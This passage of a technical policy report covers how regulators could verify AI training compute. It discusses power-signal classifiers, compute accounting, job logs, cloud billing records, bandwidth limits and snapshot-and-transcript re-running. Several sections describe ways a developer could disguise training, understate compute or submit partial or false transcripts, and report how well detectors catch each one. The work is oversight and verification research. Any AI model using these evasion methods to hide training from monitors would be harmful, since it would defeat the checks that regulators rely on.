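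An estimate of compute from energy also counts the operations used to recompute activations, which the Commission lets providers exclude. The V100 researcher avoided this problem by calibrating against the operations the model's design requires. The calibration would be inaccurate if a developer recomputed much more or much less than the calibration workloads did.

### What changes when a chip is training

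A chip's total energy use over a period reveals little about what the chip was doing, because it doesn't show how power varied over time. That pattern is more informative. Training, unlike inference, updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. The update moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so memory speed limits it and the chip briefly draws less current.

When many chips train a model together, their power draw also rises and falls in step, typically about once a second. They compute at high power, then exchange data at lower power, because they must combine their results before each update. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3% of power headroom, compared with about 21% for inference.

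Traffic between chips can help to identify training for the same reason, although it did not improve the V100 estimates of how much training took place. Inference on a large model also involves several chips, but the traffic follows a different pattern, and a group of chips serving text needs to send relatively little data outside the group. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference by limiting the data that can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still serve a text model but could not efficiently join a large training run.

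Numerical precision is a much weaker sign. Developers have often trained in 16-bit formats and used smaller ones for inference, but they don't have to. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, and a company can serve a model in the format it used for training. Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced state could easily fake several measures, including precision, power draw and bandwidth use.

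Average power isn't reliable either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that the energy use of training is unavoidable, because processing a given number of tokens takes three times as much arithmetic in training as in inference. But an outside observer doesn't know the number of tokens, and a chip that trains on one million tokens performs about as many operations as one that processes three million during inference. The comparison therefore helps only if the verifier has an independent estimate of how much text the chip processed.

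### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

The usual way to identify training is to record many known workloads and let a program learn how they differ. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

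Their program calculated 30 features of each recording, mostly describing how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. It then classified the recordings using random forests, each of which combines the votes of many decision trees. One forest separated AI from other work, and another separated training from inference. On models absent from its training data, the program classified 97% of recordings correctly. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

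The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a verifier might not need especially fast equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. They tested each one with a classifier that had learned only from the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model being trained, but adding a rule that looks for signs of an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower on the models for which the paper lists speeds.

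Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and six other signals once a second. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of NVIDIA chip, on machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier, also a random forest, only had to decide whether a chip was training. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, and its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4% when tested on a chip type that was not in its training data.

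They then spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on disguises it had not been trained on. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which they designed using knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, partly because of the traffic between the chips.

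With these figures, the classifier would raise many false flags in a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If 10,000 chips were doing only inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. A single chip would trigger nearly 90 false flags a day if the verifier checked it every 30 seconds. The verifier could reduce false flags by requiring higher confidence or several flags in a row, but it would then miss more training or notice it later.

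The source of the measurements matters as much as their accuracy. The operator controls the software that reads the built-in sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only with tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel to the verifier and protected monitoring software. A probe on the power cable avoids most of that problem, but someone has to install it in the data centre and guard it.

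### A check that learns only the permitted work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and they may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead that inspectors briefly get enough access to confirm that a chip is doing permitted work, and record its power draw as a reference. Afterwards, the inspectors would monitor only the power draw and investigate anything that didn't resemble the reference.

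Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this idea on one H200 in November 2026 (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran it, did unrelated work or sat idle. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

The check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each recording. Unusual recordings take fewer splits than those that resemble many others. Kimpson fitted the forest only to permitted work and used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for flagging a five-second window. The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows.

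The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it was developed using none of them. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes that counted towards the result. These lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

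The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The chip generated text for only about 29 minutes, with no false alarms, which is too little data to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour during text generation. Reading prompts was not tested separately that day. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips.

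An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a scientific calculation or a new model that the operator forgot to declare. On undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that carried out every training step but threw away the updates, so an alarm doesn't prove that any model changed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

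Kimpson's recordings also show that a classifier's high accuracy in one laboratory is little guide to its performance elsewhere. He applied both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own data from the same model of chip. The version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of prompt reading but completely missed one of those three runs. His equipment and workloads differed from theirs, so these results don't show which approach is better in general.

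### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check can be no more reliable than its reference. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which trigger alarms during permitted work, from silent ones, which let hidden training go undetected.

When he left idling out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that immediately and could make a new recording. When he included idling in the recordings that set the threshold but not in those that fitted the forest, the forest still scored idling as unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, but it appeared to be working well because it raised no alarm during permitted work.

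Training during the reference recording has the same effect, because the check then treats training as normal or sets the threshold too high. Inspectors would have to be sure that the chip does only permitted work during the recording, so Kimpson recommends that they witness it. This requires at least temporary access to the code or another way to confirm what is running.

The reference should also cover more than one day. In a smaller test, a check using a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. A company that serves many models to a changing number of users would need a much larger set of recordings, and Kimpson didn't test how well the check works as that set grows.

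Inspectors can test for silent failures by asking the operator to run known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The blinded monitor above flagged only 0.17% of such training, so one test would have exposed it. But a monitor that flags obvious training can still miss training that is better hidden. A useful test has to resemble the hidden work inspectors are worried about, so they still need to anticipate disguises to some extent.

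### The distance to a working system

Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. None of the physical experiments comes close to that.

| Experiment | Chips measured together | Models | Recording time | Tests against evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP estimates from energy | 2 | Small, trained on random tokens | 880 short runs | Five strategies, by the same researcher |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 4 to 21 billion parameters | About 2 hours | Four fixed strategies |
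| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 | Training up to 70 billion parameters | About 117 chip-hours | Five rounds of adaptation, by the same team |
| Kimpson | 1 | 168 million parameters | 23.4 hours | Five fixed kinds, not adapted to the check |

Only Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises that adapted to the detector, and no experiment involved an independent team trying to evade it. The evasion results should therefore count as a best case for the verifier. However, a large training run might be easier to recognise than the single-chip runs in most of these tests, because thousands of chips have to synchronise their work.

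*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a data centre's total power can reveal AI training. Its program tracks the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training in that power, even as the rhythm speeds up or slows down. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a main training run. The simulated meter needed to take only two readings a second, so a single ordinary meter outside the operator's control might be able to monitor thousands of chips.

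The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small real training test, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a developer would have to nearly double its training compute for a 13% chance of going undetected for a day.

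The simulation uses a published model of training power, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference model themselves and couldn't check either model against measurements from a real facility. Their method doesn't cover training in which the chips are not synchronised. It may also misclassify large batches of inference as training, because they can repeat in a similar rhythm. Equipment that data centres install to protect the grid from power swings could weaken the signal, though a meter closer to the chips might recover it.

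Even a reliable classifier would show only that training was under way. It wouldn't identify the model being trained or measure the number of operations, which would still have to be estimated from energy use or reported by the developer.

### What these methods would make of reinforcement learning

None of the three sets of recordings used to classify real chips included reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples contained only forward passes that read a prompt, not text generation. All their training recordings contained a complete parameter update, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. Their detection rates therefore don't apply to the long periods between updates when a model generates rollouts.

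Olmo 3's developers used 160 chips to generate text and 64 to update the model. A perfect classifier that looked at each chip separately would label the first group, 71% of the chips, as doing inference. Those labels would correctly describe the chips' physical work, but a verifier who added up only the chips labelled as training would leave out generation that the European Commission appears to count towards training compute.

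If the same chips alternate between generation and updates, the classification depends on when the verifier looks. Generation took 81% to 87% of a typical step in the CantoneseLLM project, so most five-second windows would contain no update. Continuous monitoring should eventually catch an update. The verifier could then treat the whole period as reinforcement learning, but would need a way to exclude any time the chips spent serving customers.

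Estimates based on energy would probably err in the opposite direction and be too high. The chips that generated text for Olmo 3 drew about 600 watts each, or 41 megawatt-hours over 68,500 GPU-hours. At roughly 2 picojoules per operation, about what a chip drawing 600 watts would use at Olmo 3's pre-training speed, that energy would correspond to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the 18.7 billion tokens used in updates took only about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the estimate would be about 60 times too high, or somewhat less if the developers discarded many rollouts.

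A separate calibration for text generation might reduce this error. Including memory activity didn't improve the V100 estimates, but it could be much more useful here, because moving data takes up most of the time in generation. The verifier would first have to know which chips were generating text and when, so the energy estimate would depend on correct classification.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as the two grow more alike. Rollouts already pose this problem. A chip performs the same computation whether the text it generates goes to a customer or into the next training update, so measuring its power cannot show where the text went.

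Reinforcement learning is difficult for the signature check to handle. If the operator declares only text generation for customers, chips that generate rollouts with the same model could match the reference and go undetected. If the operator declares reinforcement learning as permitted work, the reference has to include parameter updates, so the check would also accept similar updates that train an undeclared model.

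## Accounting for all of a company's chips

Compute accounting checks whether a company has left a large training run out of its declaration. A verifier calculates how much computation all of the company's chips could have done in a given period, then subtracts the computation the company reported. If the difference is too small for a large training run, the company hasn't left one out. A sensor on one chip can't show this, because the run could have happened on other chips.

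### How the sum works

The simplest version of the account is in GPU-hours:

chips × hours = training + inference + research + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours. It declares 6 million hours for training, 10 million for serving customers, 3.5 million for research and 1.3 million of idle time, which leaves 800,000 hours unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the company could have performed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours. That is too little for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about seven million hours. The account can therefore be inexact, as long as the unexplained hours are too few for the run the verifier is worried about.

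However, the account would still balance if seven million of the hours declared as serving customers had really gone into training, or if the company had another 10,000 chips that nobody had counted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats accounting for the chips in known data centres as one of several tasks. A verifier also has to check that declared jobs were what the company claims, and that there are no hidden data centres. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored chips.

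Counting hours can also hide spare capacity. A chip that generates text may do only a few per cent of the arithmetic it could do, yet all its hours are accounted for. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with an independent estimate of the total from sensors such as power meters. They list an unsolved research problem, which is how to calculate the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster and the power it should draw. Without that calculation, a verifier can't tell whether a job needed all the chips the company assigned to it.

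### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published measurements of how it divides its compute. It gave as one reason that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The figures cover 13 to 20 July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of them:

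- Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development.
- Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12%.

These figures can't account for all of a company's chips, because both are shares of research compute and leave out the chips that served customers. The two shares may also overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research. Neither separates the training of released models from experiments, and a single week would include only part of a training run that lasted months.

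Anthropic's IPO filing covers more of its computing but gives the amounts in dollars. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, which would make the inference share about 40%. Epoch AI derived the 2025 inference figure indirectly, from press reports of Anthropic's revenue and profit margin.

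Prices vary between chips and contracts, so dollars convert only roughly into operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, $8.9 billion buys 4.45 billion hours, equivalent to about a million H100s running for six months. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, those chips could perform 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If half of that went to research and development, and safety work kept its July share of 6% for the whole period, safety work had enough chip time for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice California's threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained a large model as part of its safety work, but the share is too large to rule it out.

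The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could learn much more from the underlying job records than from these percentages.

### A log of every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for keeping such records. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Their proposal has four steps for giving other companies and the public a reason to believe that a company has made this shift.

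1. **Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the text later feeds into training. Entries for research point to the code and datasets, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. The company also estimates idle time, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work.
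3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. Larger projects are more likely to be in the sample.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In an invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute capacity for capabilities research and 4% for other research. Serving customers takes 19%, plus another 2% for answers that the company later uses in training. Programs that check for misuse take 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

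A company may train on answers it previously gave customers, which chip measurements can't reveal. The field for text that feeds into training could record this reuse, but someone would have to update the entries afterward. The auditor could then add the compute used to generate those answers where a counting rule requires it.

The log is less suited to calculating the training compute of a particular model. Dean and Larsen require a model's name for inference and monitoring jobs, but for research jobs, which include training, they list only code and datasets. Their capabilities research category also combines final training runs with experiments, data generation and the company's internal use of AI. Checking a figure such as Anthropic's "under 10^26 operations" would also require each training entry to identify the checkpoint the run started from and the one it produced.

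The random sample should be likely to include a large training run reported in the wrong category. Suppose a company with a million H100s puts 4% of its compute under other research, as in the example, or 13.4 million GPU-hours over two weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days would use 10.8 million GPU-hours every two weeks, or 80% of the category, so the sample would almost certainly include it. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be 8% of the category and would have about a 92% chance of appearing among the 30 projects sampled in any one disclosure. The auditor would still have to verify the company's description of the project.

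Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has carried out such an audit on a leading developer, so the estimate is untested. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

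### Why 6% can be a whole training run

A 6% error would be small enough for Dean and Larsen's purpose. An auditor who was wrong by six percentage points would still see a company cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%. Legal thresholds, however, are fixed numbers of operations, and the same percentage error leaves more operations unaccounted for when a company has more chips.

One million H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and 6% of that is about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

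| H100 chips | Operations in 90 days | 6% of the operations | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Below both |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above the European threshold |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Above both |

To be sure that a company with a million chips had not left out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the auditor would have to measure the company's total compute to within about 3%. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the margin would be about 0.3%. A longer accounting period makes this harder, because a run of a given size becomes a smaller share of the total.

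A million chips is no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025.

An auditor with access to the log can do better than the overall percentage suggests, because a 6% error might consist of thousands of small mistakes scattered across the company, while a training run is one large project. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours. A million chips provide 2.16 billion GPU-hours in 90 days, enough for at most 31 runs of that size, so an auditor could examine all of them. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, there could be up to 311.

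This works only if the auditor can tell which entries belong together. One training run can produce many entries for innocent reasons. Beam's pre-training recovered from interruptions 103 times, and a scheduling system might record each restart as a new job. Reinforcement learning adds separate groups of chips for generating text and for updating the model. The auditor would have to group entries by the model they contributed to before ranking them by size.

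### What cloud providers can confirm

The log belongs to the company under audit, so a verifier would want records from someone else. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records show which chips it had, how many, where and for how long. Billing records alone can be enough to check a threshold. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. A bill for those hours would imply 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 60% utilisation, and that whole range is above the European threshold.

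Such a bill would also expose a developer that had declared only 6.75 million GPU-hours and invented a number of training tokens to match.

Customers often reserve chips for long periods and pay for them whether or not they use them. The bill then gives only an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. The provider's network records could narrow the estimate, since training involves much more traffic between machines than serving a text model does. A provider can measure this traffic without reading the data.

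A developer might split or alter its jobs to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this with the capabilities they realistically have.

Detection is harder when the work is spread across several providers, because each sees only its own part. This can happen for ordinary business reasons. Cursor trained Composer 2 in three regions, and another company generated the rollouts. Anthropic has contracts for GPUs as well as Google's TPU chips, according to Downing. A regulator would have to collect records from all the providers, convert figures for different chips into a common unit, and make sure its list of providers was complete. The developer's payments to suppliers could help identify the providers.

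Some developers don't need a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some of the largest developers mainly rent while others belong to companies with their own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which has relied on rented chips, also plans to set up its own data centres. When a developer owns its data centre, its bills are internal documents, so a verifier would have to rely on purchase records, the electricity supplier's meter or inspections.

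Confidentiality is another obstacle, because job records would reveal the size of a developer's experiments, the datasets it uses and the models it has not announced. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a job log contains a lot of such information. A compute auditor could work under terms like METR's, reading the full log and publishing only the totals and any unresolved discrepancies, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

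A European regulator also has a jurisdiction problem, because most large AI data centres are outside Europe. If the AI Act doesn't let the European Commission demand records from cloud companies, the Commission could presumably ask the developer for its invoices and then ask the cloud company to confirm them voluntarily. A cloud company bound by confidentiality terms or by another country's laws might refuse.

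### Looking for runs that nobody declared

These records cover only companies and data centres the verifier already knows about. To find others, it would need the customer identification and the register of large clusters that Erben and colleagues proposed. The register would also supply the number of chips, which is the starting point for every compute account.

The register's minimum cluster size should depend on the training compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,250, or fewer if the developer has more time. A register for the American thresholds could therefore leave out many clusters that a European one would need to include. Because newer chips are faster, the minimum should be set by computing capacity, not the number of chips. Similar reasoning applies to customer identification, where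 providers have to add up what a customer rents over months.

A state that doesn't trust another state's register can look for data centres from outside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe several ways to do this without the other state's permission:

- Commercial satellites can see objects less than a metre across, including cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat that chips give off.
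- Electricity data can reveal unusual consumption and allow a rough estimate of a site's computing capacity.
- Customs records can show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres need.
- Banks can flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

All of these have precedents outside AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The US State Department, through its Blue Lantern programme, checks buyers of American defence equipment before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

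These methods are better at finding buildings than at finding training runs. A satellite image can't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may detect only large violations. The 32,500 chips in the example above would draw about 23 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling, and the 3,250 chips would draw only 2.3 megawatts. The smaller cluster could easily share an ordinary commercial data centre with other users, and the building would not stand out.

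Estimates of how many chips a whole country has will probably be imprecise too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay about verification, puts the median error at 15% for past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would be hard to know whether a country had diverted 5% of them. For a country with five million H100-class chips, 5% would be 250,000 chips, which could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

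People who work on a hidden training run could report it even if no instrument detects it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, while the technical methods they examine still need a lot of research. They are less sure how well such programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A run that needs only a small team would be less likely to be exposed than one that involves hundreds of engineers and data-centre staff.

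Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and payment for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. The EU's AI Act has no such reward, but at the same rates a €15 million fine under the Act would bring an informant €1.5 million to €4.5 million.

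Money and legal protection may not be enough to persuade people to come forward in a state that punishes informants or controls their communications. Regular in-person interviews with inspectors would give staff a chance to speak without having to make contact first. An agreement would have to give inspectors access to the staff.

### Taking inference clusters out of the account

A verifier could also shorten the account by leaving out the hour-by-hour activity of any clusters that physically can't take part in a large training run.

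Limits on communication between chips could achieve this, because machines that train a model together have to combine their results before every update. Scher and Thiergart suggested limiting the data that leaves a group of 128 chips, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives figures for how strict such a limit could be.

The table shows how long it would take to send one 16-bit number for each of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, about 810 gigabytes in total, over three types of connection. Without compression, a machine has to exchange roughly this much data at each training step.

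| Connection between racks | Speed | Time to send 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed network used for training | 400 gigabytes per second | 2 seconds |
| Ordinary cables at internet speed | 100 megabytes per second | 2¼ hours |
| Monitored limit for serving text | 100 kilobytes per second | 94 days |

At the lowest speed, a single exchange would take longer than Meta's whole training run, which took about 78 days if it used 16,384 chips throughout.

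Serving text needs little communication. The essay estimates that Google had about three million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. With about 100 H100-equivalents in a rack, each rack would handle roughly 6,000 tokens per second, or a little over 20 kilobytes per second. (The essay gives 12 billion tokens per second, which must be a slip, but its figure of 20 kilobytes is about right.) Google also uses many of its chips for training, so a rack that only served customers would handle more than this average. If a third of the racks did all the serving, each would need about 70 kilobytes per second, which leaves little margin below the limit, and images and video would exceed it.

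The operator could disconnect the high-speed cables between racks or install simple devices that measure the traffic and confirm that it stays under the limit. By the essay's estimate, a year would be enough to put either measure in place securely. Loading a new model at 100 kilobytes per second would take months, so operators would also need a faster, supervised route for approved models. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody reconnected the cables or added new ones.

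Suppose a company with a million H100s placed 600,000 of them behind such limits. The account would then cover only 400,000 chips, which can perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. An error of 6% would be 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, now below the American threshold of 10^26 but still seven times the European threshold of 10^25.

The exclusion depends on training still needing much more communication than inference, which better training methods could change. It also covers only parameter updates, so a cluster subject to the limits could still generate text for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Much of that compute appears to count towards a model's total under the European rule, and the verifier would have to find out from the company's log whether the text went into training.

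## Re-running or proving a declared training run

Compute accounting can show that a company has declared a use for all its chips, but not that the chips did what the company declared. To check a particular run, a verifier can repeat part of it and compare the results, or the company can supply a mathematical proof that the run took place. Both approaches need records made during training, because a finished model doesn't show how many steps produced it.

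### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to create such records. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip holds in memory. The software also stores a hash of this snapshot, which is a short string of digits calculated from the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash.
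2. The developer keeps the snapshots and a training transcript for every run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the matching snapshot and a transcript that explains how training led to it.

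The timing is random so that the developer can't load a harmless model just before a snapshot. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave visible damage, so inspectors have to see the chips.

The developer needs a transcript even for small runs, because a fragment of a model doesn't show how much training came before it. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell which chips should get one.

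### How many checks a verifier needs

Suppose a share f of all snapshots come from undeclared training. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 1%, 100 checks succeed 63% of the time and 300 checks succeed 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of snapshots, so ruling out a given share takes no more checks at a large company than at a small one.

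However, a run at a legal threshold is a smaller share of a larger company's computing. At a company with a million H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would be 3.2% of the total over 90 days, and 92 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need about 930 checks. These numbers assume that a check of undeclared training always detects it. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

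Shavit uses the same reasoning to decide how many chips to inspect. An inspected chip is useful only if it took part in the run and saved a snapshot during it. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 9,600 of them for a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, about 9.2% of its chips hold evidence, and 24 inspections have a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit more cautiously assumes that chips run at their peak speed. The run would then need only 3,900 chips, and the verifier would need 62 inspections for the same 90% chance.

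A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so the formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. If companies must declare all their training, any snapshot that no transcript accounts for would be evidence of a violation.

Shavit also estimated that, in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The ten million chips would equal 30 million H100s, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates exist now.

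### Re-running part of a transcript

To test a transcript, the verifier re-runs a few segments of it, because re-running all of it would take as much compute as the original training. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains from it on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript.

If Meta had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B, re-running ten of the segments between them would take 1% of the original compute, or 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speed Meta reported, this would take 1,000 H100s 11 days. The checkpoints would fill at least 810 terabytes. The verifier would also see the developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit proposes running the verification on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and that outputs only whether the transcript passed.

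Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, name two properties that this kind of check needs:

- **Faithfulness** means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced.
- **Uniqueness** means that the developer can't find a second set of training data that would honestly lead to the same final model, even with a lot of time and computing power.

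Re-running segments tests whether a transcript is faithful, but a developer could pass with an accurate transcript of only part of the training. For example, it could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, describe the checkpoint at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP as a random starting point, and submit an accurate transcript of the remaining 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Every segment would pass, and the declared total would be below the European threshold. The transcript alone would not reveal the omission, though a compute account might still show the missing chip time.

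Choi and colleagues prevent this by tying the run's starting point to the data. A program hashes every item in the dataset and uses the combined hashes to set the initial weights and the order of the data. The verifier can repeat this calculation to check the run's starting point. Changing one word of the data changes the initial weights and the order, so the developer can't easily design a false dataset that leads to a model it already has.

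### Proof of training data

Because re-running training takes a lot of compute, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less and covers every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage is largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, and then fades. The verifier samples text from each segment and checks whether the model's predictions of it improved at the checkpoint that follows the segment.

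The test requires four measurements for each sampled item, each using about a third as much compute as training on the item. Sampling 1% of the data therefore uses 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the original run's compute. Re-running suspicious segments takes additional compute.

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript, mainly with a version of GPT-2 that has 124 million parameters:

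| False transcript | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined together, which hides the training before the join | The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The model's predictions don't improve at the right moments |
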